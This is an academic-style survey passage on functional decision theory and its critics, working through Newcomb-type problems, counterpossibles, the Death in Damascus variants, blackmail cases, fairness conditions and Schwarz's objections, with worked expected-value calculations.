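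The lesion can affect her behaviour by changing her goals, which are part of the input to her decision function, but it cannot change what that fixed function returns for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw two output variables, one for an FDT agent who loves smoking and one for an FDT agent who mildly dislikes it. The lesion determines which of them controls the act, and she cannot tell which. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion. If the smoking-lover's function returns "smoke", the expected gain is p × $1,000, because that function controls her only if she has the lesion. The value of p is the same whichever output she imagines, so she smokes. Drawing a variable for each function the agent might be running also offers a way to handle agents who cannot observe their own goals, a case Yudkowsky had left out of TDT.

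Benjamin Levinstein and Soares published the final version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. In one of their examples, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on what her function returns.

Levinstein and Soares also consider a predictor who looks up what you will do in a reliable appointment book. He doesn't run a copy of you, and the book doesn't compute anything, but they still count his prediction as dependent because they think the book's entry depends on what your decision procedure returns. This again goes beyond two systems computing the same function. They also want to count a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of you, though they concede that "there is as yet no full theory" of the similarity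 this requires. Philosophers and forum writers have since tried to say when two systems run the same procedure.

In some problems, it is unclear where the arrows should go. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares suggest that to be a psychopath is to be disposed to act in certain ways. If so, whether you are one depends on your decision function, and an FDT agent refrains because she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button.

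But they also mention another way to model the case, in which psychopathy bypasses the agent's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. Psychopathy then works like a lesion, and an FDT agent would rely on how likely she was to be a psychopath before she considered pressing the button. If that was unlikely enough, she might press it. The formula cannot settle which graph is right, because it takes the graph as an input. Drescher had likewise warned in 2010 that TDT's advice varies with how one settles what depends on what.

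### Imagining that a function returns something else

If an FDT agent's decision function returns "one box", it does so by logical necessity, and "this function returns 'two boxes'" is as impossible as "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159". Philosophers call a "what if" with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*. Standard logic is no help in evaluating one, because anything follows from a contradiction. Assuming that the function returns "two boxes" would let us conclude both that box B is empty and that it is full.

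Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to use an operator called "true", which would take a logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which that sentence held. The agent would then maximise E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)) without needing a separate graph. They said they did not know how to define this operator, so their published formula instead requires someone to supply a graph that already shows how changing a function's output would affect everything else.

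A CDT agent needs a graph too, but Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe how someone could in principle measure the probabilities that CDT uses by finding agents like themselves and randomly assigning each an act in a way that no predictor could foresee. This method would not work for FDT, because an experimenter cannot assign a new output to a fixed function. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering subjunctive dependence from evidence perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

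They considered a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid impossible suppositions. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list and imitates the best one. Her actual function, d, searches the list but is not on it. But Newcomb's predictor has modelled d. If the agent imagines using another function while the predictor still models d, she breaks the link between her act and the prediction. To keep the link, she has to imagine that everyone who models d predicts as though d behaved like the other function, which is another counterpossible.

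Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a few kinds of questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function returned something else. People answer such questions fairly well whenever they notice that someone is predicting them.

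The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. Someone who explores an open conjecture doesn't know which side is impossible, whereas the FDT agent in front of Newcomb's boxes is almost certain that she won't take both. Soares and Benja Fallenstein had given a better example in a 2015 paper. If P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), then much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That conditional would still seem true after a proof that P ≠ NP. So even a known impossibility can have consequences that seem sensible, but it remains unclear what makes one consequence right and another wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their formula has "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, which is hard to reconcile with calling the gap merely technical.

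Kocurek prefers CDT, but argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) that the problem arises less often than FDT's defenders suppose. "My decision function" can mean the particular function I in fact run, which could not have returned anything else, or whichever function I run, which might have been a different one. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their decisions, so they can suppose that theirs, whichever it is, returns "two boxes" without supposing anything impossible. An agent needs counterpossibles only if she is certain which function she runs and would remain certain while supposing that it returned something else. An AI that can read its own source code might be such an agent.

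This resembles FDT′, except that the agent imagines having run a different function all along, so that the predictor would have modelled that one. It seems to work for Newcomb's problem, but less clearly for twins, because if you had run a different function, your twin might still have run the old one. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar difference between the two problems when they restated FDT as a version of CDT that intervenes on the agent's decision rule. In their graph for Newcomb's problem, the rule influences the prediction by ordinary causation, so intervening on the rule is enough for the theory to recommend one-boxing. FDT's logical dependence makes a difference only for the twins.

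For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To suppose that a function returns something it doesn't, the agent considers other interpretations of the terms she uses to describe it and checks what would be true under them. The number of interpretations is vast, and Kocurek leaves open how to decide which are reasonable. Without an answer, the agent still cannot tell whether box B would be empty.

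### Two attempts to fill the gap

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two attempts to formalize reasoning about what would happen if a deterministic program gave a different output. The paper discusses UDT, but FDT also lacks a full formal account of this reasoning. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

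One attempt uses a graph with a node for the program, A(), and arrows from it to both players' acts. Changing the node changes both acts, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a physical description of the world, even if its opponent had written the same algorithm in another programming language or disguised it.

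It would also have to recognise partial copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Cooperating is better, but to find this out the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's action depends on both A() and a source of randomness. Searching the world for exact copies of A() would not produce that graph. It is also unclear how changing A() should affect other programs that correlate with it without referring to it, or that use a rough model of it.

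The other attempt does without the graph. The environment is itself a program, E(), which contains the agent and computes the outcome. The procedure goes as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the available acts one by one.
3. For each act a and outcome o, search for a proof that if A() returns a, then E() returns o.
4. Return the first act for which there is such a proof.

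In the twins' dilemma, the search begins with the outcome worth 3. It finds no proof that either act leads there, since the twins always act alike. It moves on to the outcome worth 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". Nobody has to locate the agent's copies in advance, because any valid proof about the outcome already accounts for them.

This procedure could not run on a real computer, since it has to know whether a proof exists even when a search would never end. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted to define the best act, not write a practical program. They were more concerned that the procedure needs a proof of a definite outcome, which may not exist when chance is involved. Replacing proofs with conditional probabilities brings back the original difficulty, because the usual definition of conditional probability does not cover conditioning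 on an act that has probability zero, as any act the program certainly won't take does.

The procedure can also recommend the wrong act. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its program always returns Low. The program provably never returns Med, and anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

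Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, showed that this error does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure never returns a certain act. Then there would also be a proof that this act leads to the best outcome, so the procedure would return either that act or an earlier one with a proof of the same outcome. It can't return that act, because there is a proof that it won't, so it must return an earlier one, which really does lead to the best outcome. The procedure therefore gets the best outcome it can prove for itself, but it is still unreliable for judging what another program ought to have done. Soares and Fallenstein found this troubling and doubted that logical implication was the right way to formalise these hypotheticals.

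A longer version of the work, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), raises a further problem, using a game from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1, so its better predictions leave it worse off. Yudkowsky had met a similar difficulty with TDT when he asked whose reasoning counts as coming first.

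### Death in Damascus

Defenders of FDT could still argue for it using problems in which the dependence seems obvious. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its name from one that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death finds you in Damascus and says that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor and has already chosen the city where he predicts you will be. If you are in the same city as him tomorrow, you die. You value your life at $1,000.

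A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when she compares the cities. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus:

Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks better. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. In Joyce's account of CDT, she keeps adjusting her beliefs until neither city looks better. Let s be the probability that she stays:

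Stay: (1 − s) × $1,000

Flee: s × $1,000 − $1

These are equal when s is 0.5005, so she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. Joyce allows her to do either. Levinstein and Soares assume that she decides by a mental coin toss with those odds, which seems random to her but is predictable to Death. She dies every time, and nearly half the time she has also wasted $1.

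An FDT agent sets her decision function's output, and Death's location changes with it. She dies in Damascus if the output is "stay" and in Aleppo, $1 poorer, if it is "flee", so she stays.

A variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed puts more than one dollar at stake. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy it but not how it will land, so letting it choose your city gives you a 50% chance of survival. A CDT agent still holds Death's location fixed, so whatever she believes about it, she values at least one of the cities at $500 or more. She values buying the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so she refuses it. An FDT agent compares $499 with the $0 she would get by choosing a city herself, and buys the coin.

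This is an awkward result for CDT, because the agent who refuses the coin also believes that she will certainly die without it. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. They therefore add a case meant to trouble every standard version. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you:

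| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to either city is better than climbing Olympus. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, and she dies in one of the cities with nothing. An FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which Death is where she is. These are worth $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she climbs.

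A committed two-boxer may not be persuaded, since she already accepts in Newcomb's problem that the better act can go with the worse result. The random coin seems harder for her to dismiss. EDT agents also stay in Damascus, buy the coin and climb Olympus, so these cases count against CDT without favouring FDT over EDT. Levinstein and Soares's argument against EDT relies instead on a case in which an EDT agent receives a blackmail letter and pays only because paying would be good news.

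## 2017: functional decision theory's global perspective and choosing against what one sees

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version of the blackmail letter problem, an AI that plays the stock market gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter explains all this.

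An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal and that it loses only $100 million, while refusing would mean that it loses $150 million. But the two policies have very different average costs once we count the cases in which no letter comes:

Pay if asked: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

Refuse if asked: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $0 = $0.6 million

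CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come and the bad news would still have been true, so a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks the letter would not have come. It holds the bad news fixed, because that doesn't depend on its decision function, but it lets the letter in its hands vary.

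Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "global perspective". The agent asks, "What would the entire universe look like if the FDT algorithm behaved differently?" She chooses the output for which that universe is best, even if she has to imagine that a box is empty while she can see that it is full. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of the theory, describes her aim as having the best decision type rather than the best decision token.

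### What an observation changes

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher's book, shows how this works. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, who is again right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that box B is full.

The problem has to specify that the predictor predicts what the agent would do "on seeing both boxes full". MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the predictor simply predicted how many boxes the agent would take, an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking both boxes when box B was full and only one when it was empty. The predictor can avoid this by predicting the agent's rule for responding to a full box, since the rule doesn't depend on what is in the box.

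CDT and EDT agents see a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and take both boxes. An FDT agent's graph has one variable for her function's output on "full" and another for its output on "empty". They are connected like this:

output for "full" → prediction → contents of box B → which output controls the act

When she sees that box B is full, she knows to set her decision procedure's output for "full", but she still considers the worlds in which the box is empty. If she sets that output to "both boxes", then in her hypothetical the predictor has probably foreseen this, box B is probably empty, and her body is probably acting on the output for "empty".

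There are four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. An agent who sets only the output for "full" reaches the same answer. If q is the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, then taking one box is worth $990,000 + $10q and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990q. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

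A more confusing slip is that their formula for this step includes the condition that the agent observes a full box, which their general formula for FDT leaves out. If we read the formula literally, she sets the output and then considers only worlds where the box is full, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. They leave the condition out of their arithmetic, so they clearly mean her to take only one box.

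MacDermott and colleagues show how much depends on this condition by sorting theories according to whether the agent holds her observations fixed while she compares options. Four of their six combinations are:

| | Transparent Newcomb | Twins' prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, observations fixed (the usual kind) | Take both | Defect |
| CDT, observations not fixed | Take one | Defect |
| FDT, observations fixed | Take both | Cooperate |
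| FDT, observations not fixed (the published kind) | Take one | Cooperate |

The global perspective therefore combines two ideas that someone could accept separately. The first is that the agent keeps counting worlds that her observations seem to rule out, so she takes one box here. The second is that she treats every instance of her function as varying together, which is why she cooperates with her twin.

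Yudkowsky and Soares say that the transparent Newcomb problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome in the hitchhiker problem gives the payoffs of the transparent problem: $1,000,000 for being rescued and paying, $1,001,000 for being rescued and not paying, and $1,000 for dying in the desert. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money stands out in one story and the death in the other, and they distrust intuitions that depend on how a problem is described. That is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but a causal decision theorist can do so by refusing to pay the driver.

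### Refusing a blackmailer

In Yudkowsky and Soares's "mechanical blackmail", a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

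CDT and EDT agents who receive the blackmail letter pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they will pay, so she blackmails them. Both agents would pay beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs when given the letter. If it outputs "pay", she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the letter never comes, so she refuses.

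With a perfect blackmailer, then, no FDT agent ever has to carry out her refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average costs are:

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Pay: $1,000

These are equal when e is 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares then say she pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this contradicts their own calculation, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, which makes the cost $1,100.

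The agent switches from refusing to paying when the blackmailer's error rate about refusers reaches the demand divided by the threatened harm. FDT agents therefore give in to blackmail more readily than their reputation suggests. If the blackmailer were wrong about refusers 1% of the time, the agent would pay the $1,000, because refusing would cost $10,000 on average. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens $150 million of damage, so an FDT agent would refuse unless she was wrong about refusers more than two-thirds of the time.

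When the error rate is 0.09%, an FDT agent who receives the letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She still refuses to pay, and loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because refusing is the better policy across all the worlds she counts. In William MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent who follows the best policy dies.

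A causal decision theorist might hope to get the same benefits without the global standpoint, and on Radford Neal's view this is possible in Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts. Facing such a predictor, an agent who follows CDT should take one box because she may be the simulation, just as CDT recommended paying Omega to an agent who might be a copy. Where predictions are good but far from perfect, Neal thinks the agent should take both boxes.

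In mechanical blackmail, however, this reasoning can leave a CDT agent paying. Suppose the blackmailer runs a perfect simulation of the agent, the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, and the agent expects to pay. Both the simulation and the real agent will then see the letter, so she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is the simulation, refusing would save the real agent $1,000. If she is the real agent, refusing would cost her $999,000 more than paying. So she pays, as she expected. If she instead expects to refuse, only the simulation will ever see the letter, so she must be the simulation, and she refuses. Both policies are consistent with CDT, but paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so an agent who compares whole policies would refuse. Taylor's theorem about CDT allows for this kind of case.

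### In what sense the agent is the same in every world

An agent who compares universes in this way has to locate herself in each of them. In FDT, the function from beliefs P, graph G and observation x to an act stays the same across universes, while bodies, places, dates and observations can vary. In the transparent problem, she may see a full box and run the function on "full". But if the function's output for "full" is "both boxes", she will probably see an empty box, and only the predictor will have run it on "full". Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent draw this conclusion herself, reasoning that in such a case "my brain does not implement this procedure".

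Their published formula sets the function's output for only one input, so it is narrower than "the same function" sounds. Only instances with the same P, G and x vary together. If another copy of the agent sees something different, its x is different and its output is a separate variable, which the agent holds fixed as she would a stranger's choice.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post, describes a case in which this goes badly. Someone copies a deterministic agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. They then play a prisoner's dilemma:

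| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

The guard sets the output for "guard". The inmate's act depends on the output for "inmate", which the guard holds fixed, so defecting looks better by 2 or 4. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects. They end up with 0 and −1, although they could have had 4 and 3. Without the roles, the same two copies would have cooperated.

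The post's author argues that even if both outputs depend on a deeper computation that the copies share, this doesn't help, because the formula intervenes directly on the output for "guard" and cuts every arrow leading into it. The agent would have to intervene on the deeper computation instead.

A reader pointed out that the policy form of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer but mention only in footnotes, avoids the problem. In the guard and inmate game, the agent compares four policies before taking her role into account. Cooperating in both roles averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, defecting in both averages −0.5, and each mixed policy averages 0.5, so she cooperates in either role. The post's author accepted the correction but was disappointed that the main formula omitted such an important distinction.

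The policy form of FDT treats an agent as the same chooser across all her possible observations, but it doesn't treat all followers of FDT as one chooser. Agents with different goals or different starting beliefs have different policy variables. FDT counts two systems as one chooser when they compute the same thing, so a single chooser may extend well beyond one human body but still include far fewer than everyone who accepts the theory.

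### What the prior contains

Neither form of the theory specifies how much of what the agent knows should already be included in P. Her choice in counterfactual mugging, Nesov's case of the lost coin toss, depends on this. If P still gives heads and tails equal weight, setting the output for "asked to pay" to "pay" is worth $4,950 and setting it to "refuse" is worth nothing, so she pays. If P already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, no output can change that, because the coin does not depend on her function. Paying is then worth −$100, so she refuses.

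Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent's model of the world to be a probability distribution that she has updated on her observations so far, but they also list those observations as a separate input. The guard and inmate post therefore describes it as unclear whether their theory is fully updateless.

The ambiguity matters less for the full box. If the agent builds "box B is full" into P *before* she sets her output, she still recalculates whatever depends on that output, including the contents of the box, just as a TDT agent at the cash machine recalculates her rescue. She therefore takes one box. She would take both only if she still treated the box as full *after* setting the output, as in the table above. So an agent can apply the FDT formula, choose against what she sees in the transparent problem, and still refuse to pay for a lost coin toss. If Yudkowsky and Soares want her to pay, they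 must also say which earlier state of belief she should choose from.

### Precommitment, information and utility

Yudkowsky and Soares know that taking one full box and leaving $1,000 in the other looks strange, and they offer several arguments for it. One is that CDT and EDT agents with advance notice would bind themselves to do the same. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this commitment raises an agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it.

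Parfit rejected this inference, and restating it for a new case won't persuade someone who agrees with him. Yudkowsky and Soares also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that real commitments use up resources.

They also argue from the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. An EDT agent in the transparent problem violates this. If she can't see into box B, she takes only that box and expects it to be full. If she looks, she will take both boxes, which is a sign that she will find box B empty, so she would pay for a blindfold. An FDT agent doesn't need one, because she takes only box B and finds it full whether or not she looks first. This argument counts against EDT more than CDT. Once the predictor has left, a CDT agent would take both boxes even with a blindfold on,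 so she has no reason to buy one.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments get their force from a simpler argument, that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They imagine parents hearing that their daughter follows FDT. They say this would be wonderful news, so it would be odd if another theory were correct and parents had to hide the textbooks to keep their daughter from learning it. The example does not settle much, because the parents' hope is about the disposition she has before any predictor has met her. A causal decision theorist can share that hope and still think the daughter should take both boxes once she sees that they are full.

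Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper, takes this position. He holds that taking both boxes is rational in the transparent problem because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who rationally do so leave with only $1,000. He also doubts that being a one-boxer is an advantage in general. In a later post, he asks why the disposition should matter only in Newcomb's problem, and responds with a scenario called "Newcomb's Revenge".

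### Does the theory endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT doesn't, as the agent that rewrote itself at 7am showed. Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses.

Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" shows how CDT's cutoff date can hurt an agent. A blackmailer gets hold of an AI's original source code. Before the blackmailer decides whether to threaten it, the AI then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. If it did, the blackmailer would have foreseen this from the original code and would leave the AI alone. But a CDT agent regards the blackmailer's model of it as something separate that it cannot influence. If the model predicts that the AI will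 decline the rewrite, the threat will come anyway and the AI will then want to be able to pay, so it declines. If it is certain that the model will predict this, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless version of CDT, which chooses policies, refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in this case, because it doesn't treat its own choice and the model's as one choice.

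An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter does not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because in her hypotheticals an agent who made such switches would receive more letters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT always endorses itself in fair problems. The guard and inmate game shows that this is true only of FDT's policy form.

Self-endorsement is more useful for exposing a bad theory than for confirming a good one. CDT fails by its own standard, which should trouble even its supporters. FDT passes by its own standard, but so can a silly theory. For example, an agent who always picks the option that comes first alphabetically would choose "keep my theory" over "switch to another".

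### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use an alphabetical theory of this kind to argue that no theory wins every game a mind reader could set up. She could reward the agents who follow the alphabetical theory and punish everyone else, or give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

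There is a reasonable case for the restriction to fair problems. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critical LessWrong post, imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader replied that a government could pass the same law against believers in any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the idea of fair problems with a similar symmetry argument. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor doesn't care how or why you take one box, as long as you do so predictably.

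Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. The outcome depends only on what each player does, so the game is fair by the informal definition. Intuitively, though, we should compare Fiona's result with Carl's result in a game against a copy of Carl. They know of no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

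Two later papers offer more exact conditions. Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, scores a theory by how well people would do on average if someone could make a whole population follow it. He proves that his own favoured theory, a variant of CDT tailored to each individual, does best if agents' models are correct and a theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem breaks the condition about acts if the predictor responds to signs of the agent's theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing when people follow CDT than when they follow a theory that tells them to one-box. By Sjölander's measure, the one-boxing theory does better when

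Δ > $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.1%

If the predictor looks only at age and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better.

Newcomb's problem would be unfair if fairness required a theory to affect payoffs only through acts. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a looser condition, which lets the outcome also depend on what the agent *would* do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a class of problems that meets this condition. In these problems, parts of the environment, which may be other agents, follow policies that depend on the agent's policy through a fixed function F. For an exact copy, F returns the agent's own policy. Since F takes only the policy as input, the environment cannot reward the agent for reasoning one way rather than another.

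In the game with Fiona's copy, the copy's policy changes with Fiona's but stays the same whatever Carl does. Fiona and Carl therefore have different functions F and are playing different games, so even this definition doesn't settle the case.

If the outcome depends only on the agent's policy, and we score policies by their average result under the prior, then no theory can score higher than one that picks the policy with the best average. That makes FDT's record in fair problems much less surprising. A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic but still deny that this average is the right score for an agent who already knows which box is full.

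### Control over a type and control over a token

A critic may also say that FDT rests on a delusion. An FDT agent acts as though she could control a mathematical function and, through it, a prediction that someone made yesterday. If her success in these problems comes from a mistake about what she controls, we might expect the mistake to hurt her elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT agents are in the same position. Given the state of the world and the laws of physics, a deterministic CDT agent will perform only one act, but she chooses it by imagining worlds in which she acts differently and comparing them. Likewise, an FDT agent's function has only one output for a given input, and she imagines worlds in which that output differs. If determinism prevents an FDT agent from controlling her decision type, it also prevents a CDT agent from controlling her decision token. MIRI's announcement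 gives the example of Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent must work out the value of one-boxing even though CDT agents never one-box.

The hypotheticals of both theories also contain events that don't happen. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines fooling the predictor, and an FDT agent imagines having seen something other than what it saw. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the idea of control can't help us decide between the theories.

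That seems to answer the charge of delusion. Agents don't change the past in either theory, and an FDT agent can understand physics correctly. But FDT's hypotheticals are harder to make sense of than CDT's. If a CDT agent had acted differently, the past or the laws of nature would have had to be slightly different, and we can describe such a world without contradiction. An FDT agent's hypotheticals are counterpossibles, meaning that they suppose something impossible, so FDT still needs an account of what else would change.

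## 2018 to 2020: objections that a choice must be judged from where the agent stands

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) argues that even with a full account of those hypotheticals, what would have happened to a different sort of agent has no bearing on what you should do with the options in front of you. Schwarz based this blog post on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, but the journal's editors rejected the paper.

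Suppose a secret would ruin you, and paying $1 once will keep a blackmailer quiet. She predicts people extremely well but not perfectly. You will never be in such a position again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers mostly leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because you have already received the threat.

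One commenter objected that FDT does pay small demands if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes, as in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz's case still holds if the blackmailer makes fewer mistakes. He admitted that the case settles little, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz also objected that FDT values an act largely by looking at situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. When an FDT agent considers refusing to give in to a threat, the threat probably never comes in her hypothetical, so she probably has nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if they were describing what would happen if the agent acted differently, but a hypothetical about what would happen if she refused must be one in which she does refuse. Schwarz advised them to drop such claims and say instead that the agent supposes something about FDT's output.

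### A father who followed FDT

In Schwarz's Procreation case, you are deciding whether to have children. You know that having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none.

Suppose that a life without children is worth 10 to you, a life with them is worth 1, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that in your hypotheticals your father's choice matches yours with probability 0.99:

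Have children: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Have none: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1

So the FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father takes her own existence for granted, so she compares the value of having children (1) with the value of not having them (10) and chooses not to have them.

*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a LessWrong post, replies that the FDT agent and the CDT agent face different problems, because only the FDT agent shares her father's theory. If each agent's father followed the same theory as his daughter, the CDT agent would probably not exist. That makes the comparison more even, but anyone wondering whether to have children already exists, and Schwarz would say that she should choose with that in mind.

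Schwarz's case also depends on a broad reading of FDT. A man deciding a generation earlier would have had different beliefs and observations from yours, so under the published formula an FDT agent would treat that man's choice as fixed and have no children. On Schwarz's reading, the agent considers what would happen if FDT *in general* recommended something else. Yudkowsky and Soares invite this reading when they ask how the universe would look if the FDT algorithm behaved differently.

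### Supposing that you are another kind of agent

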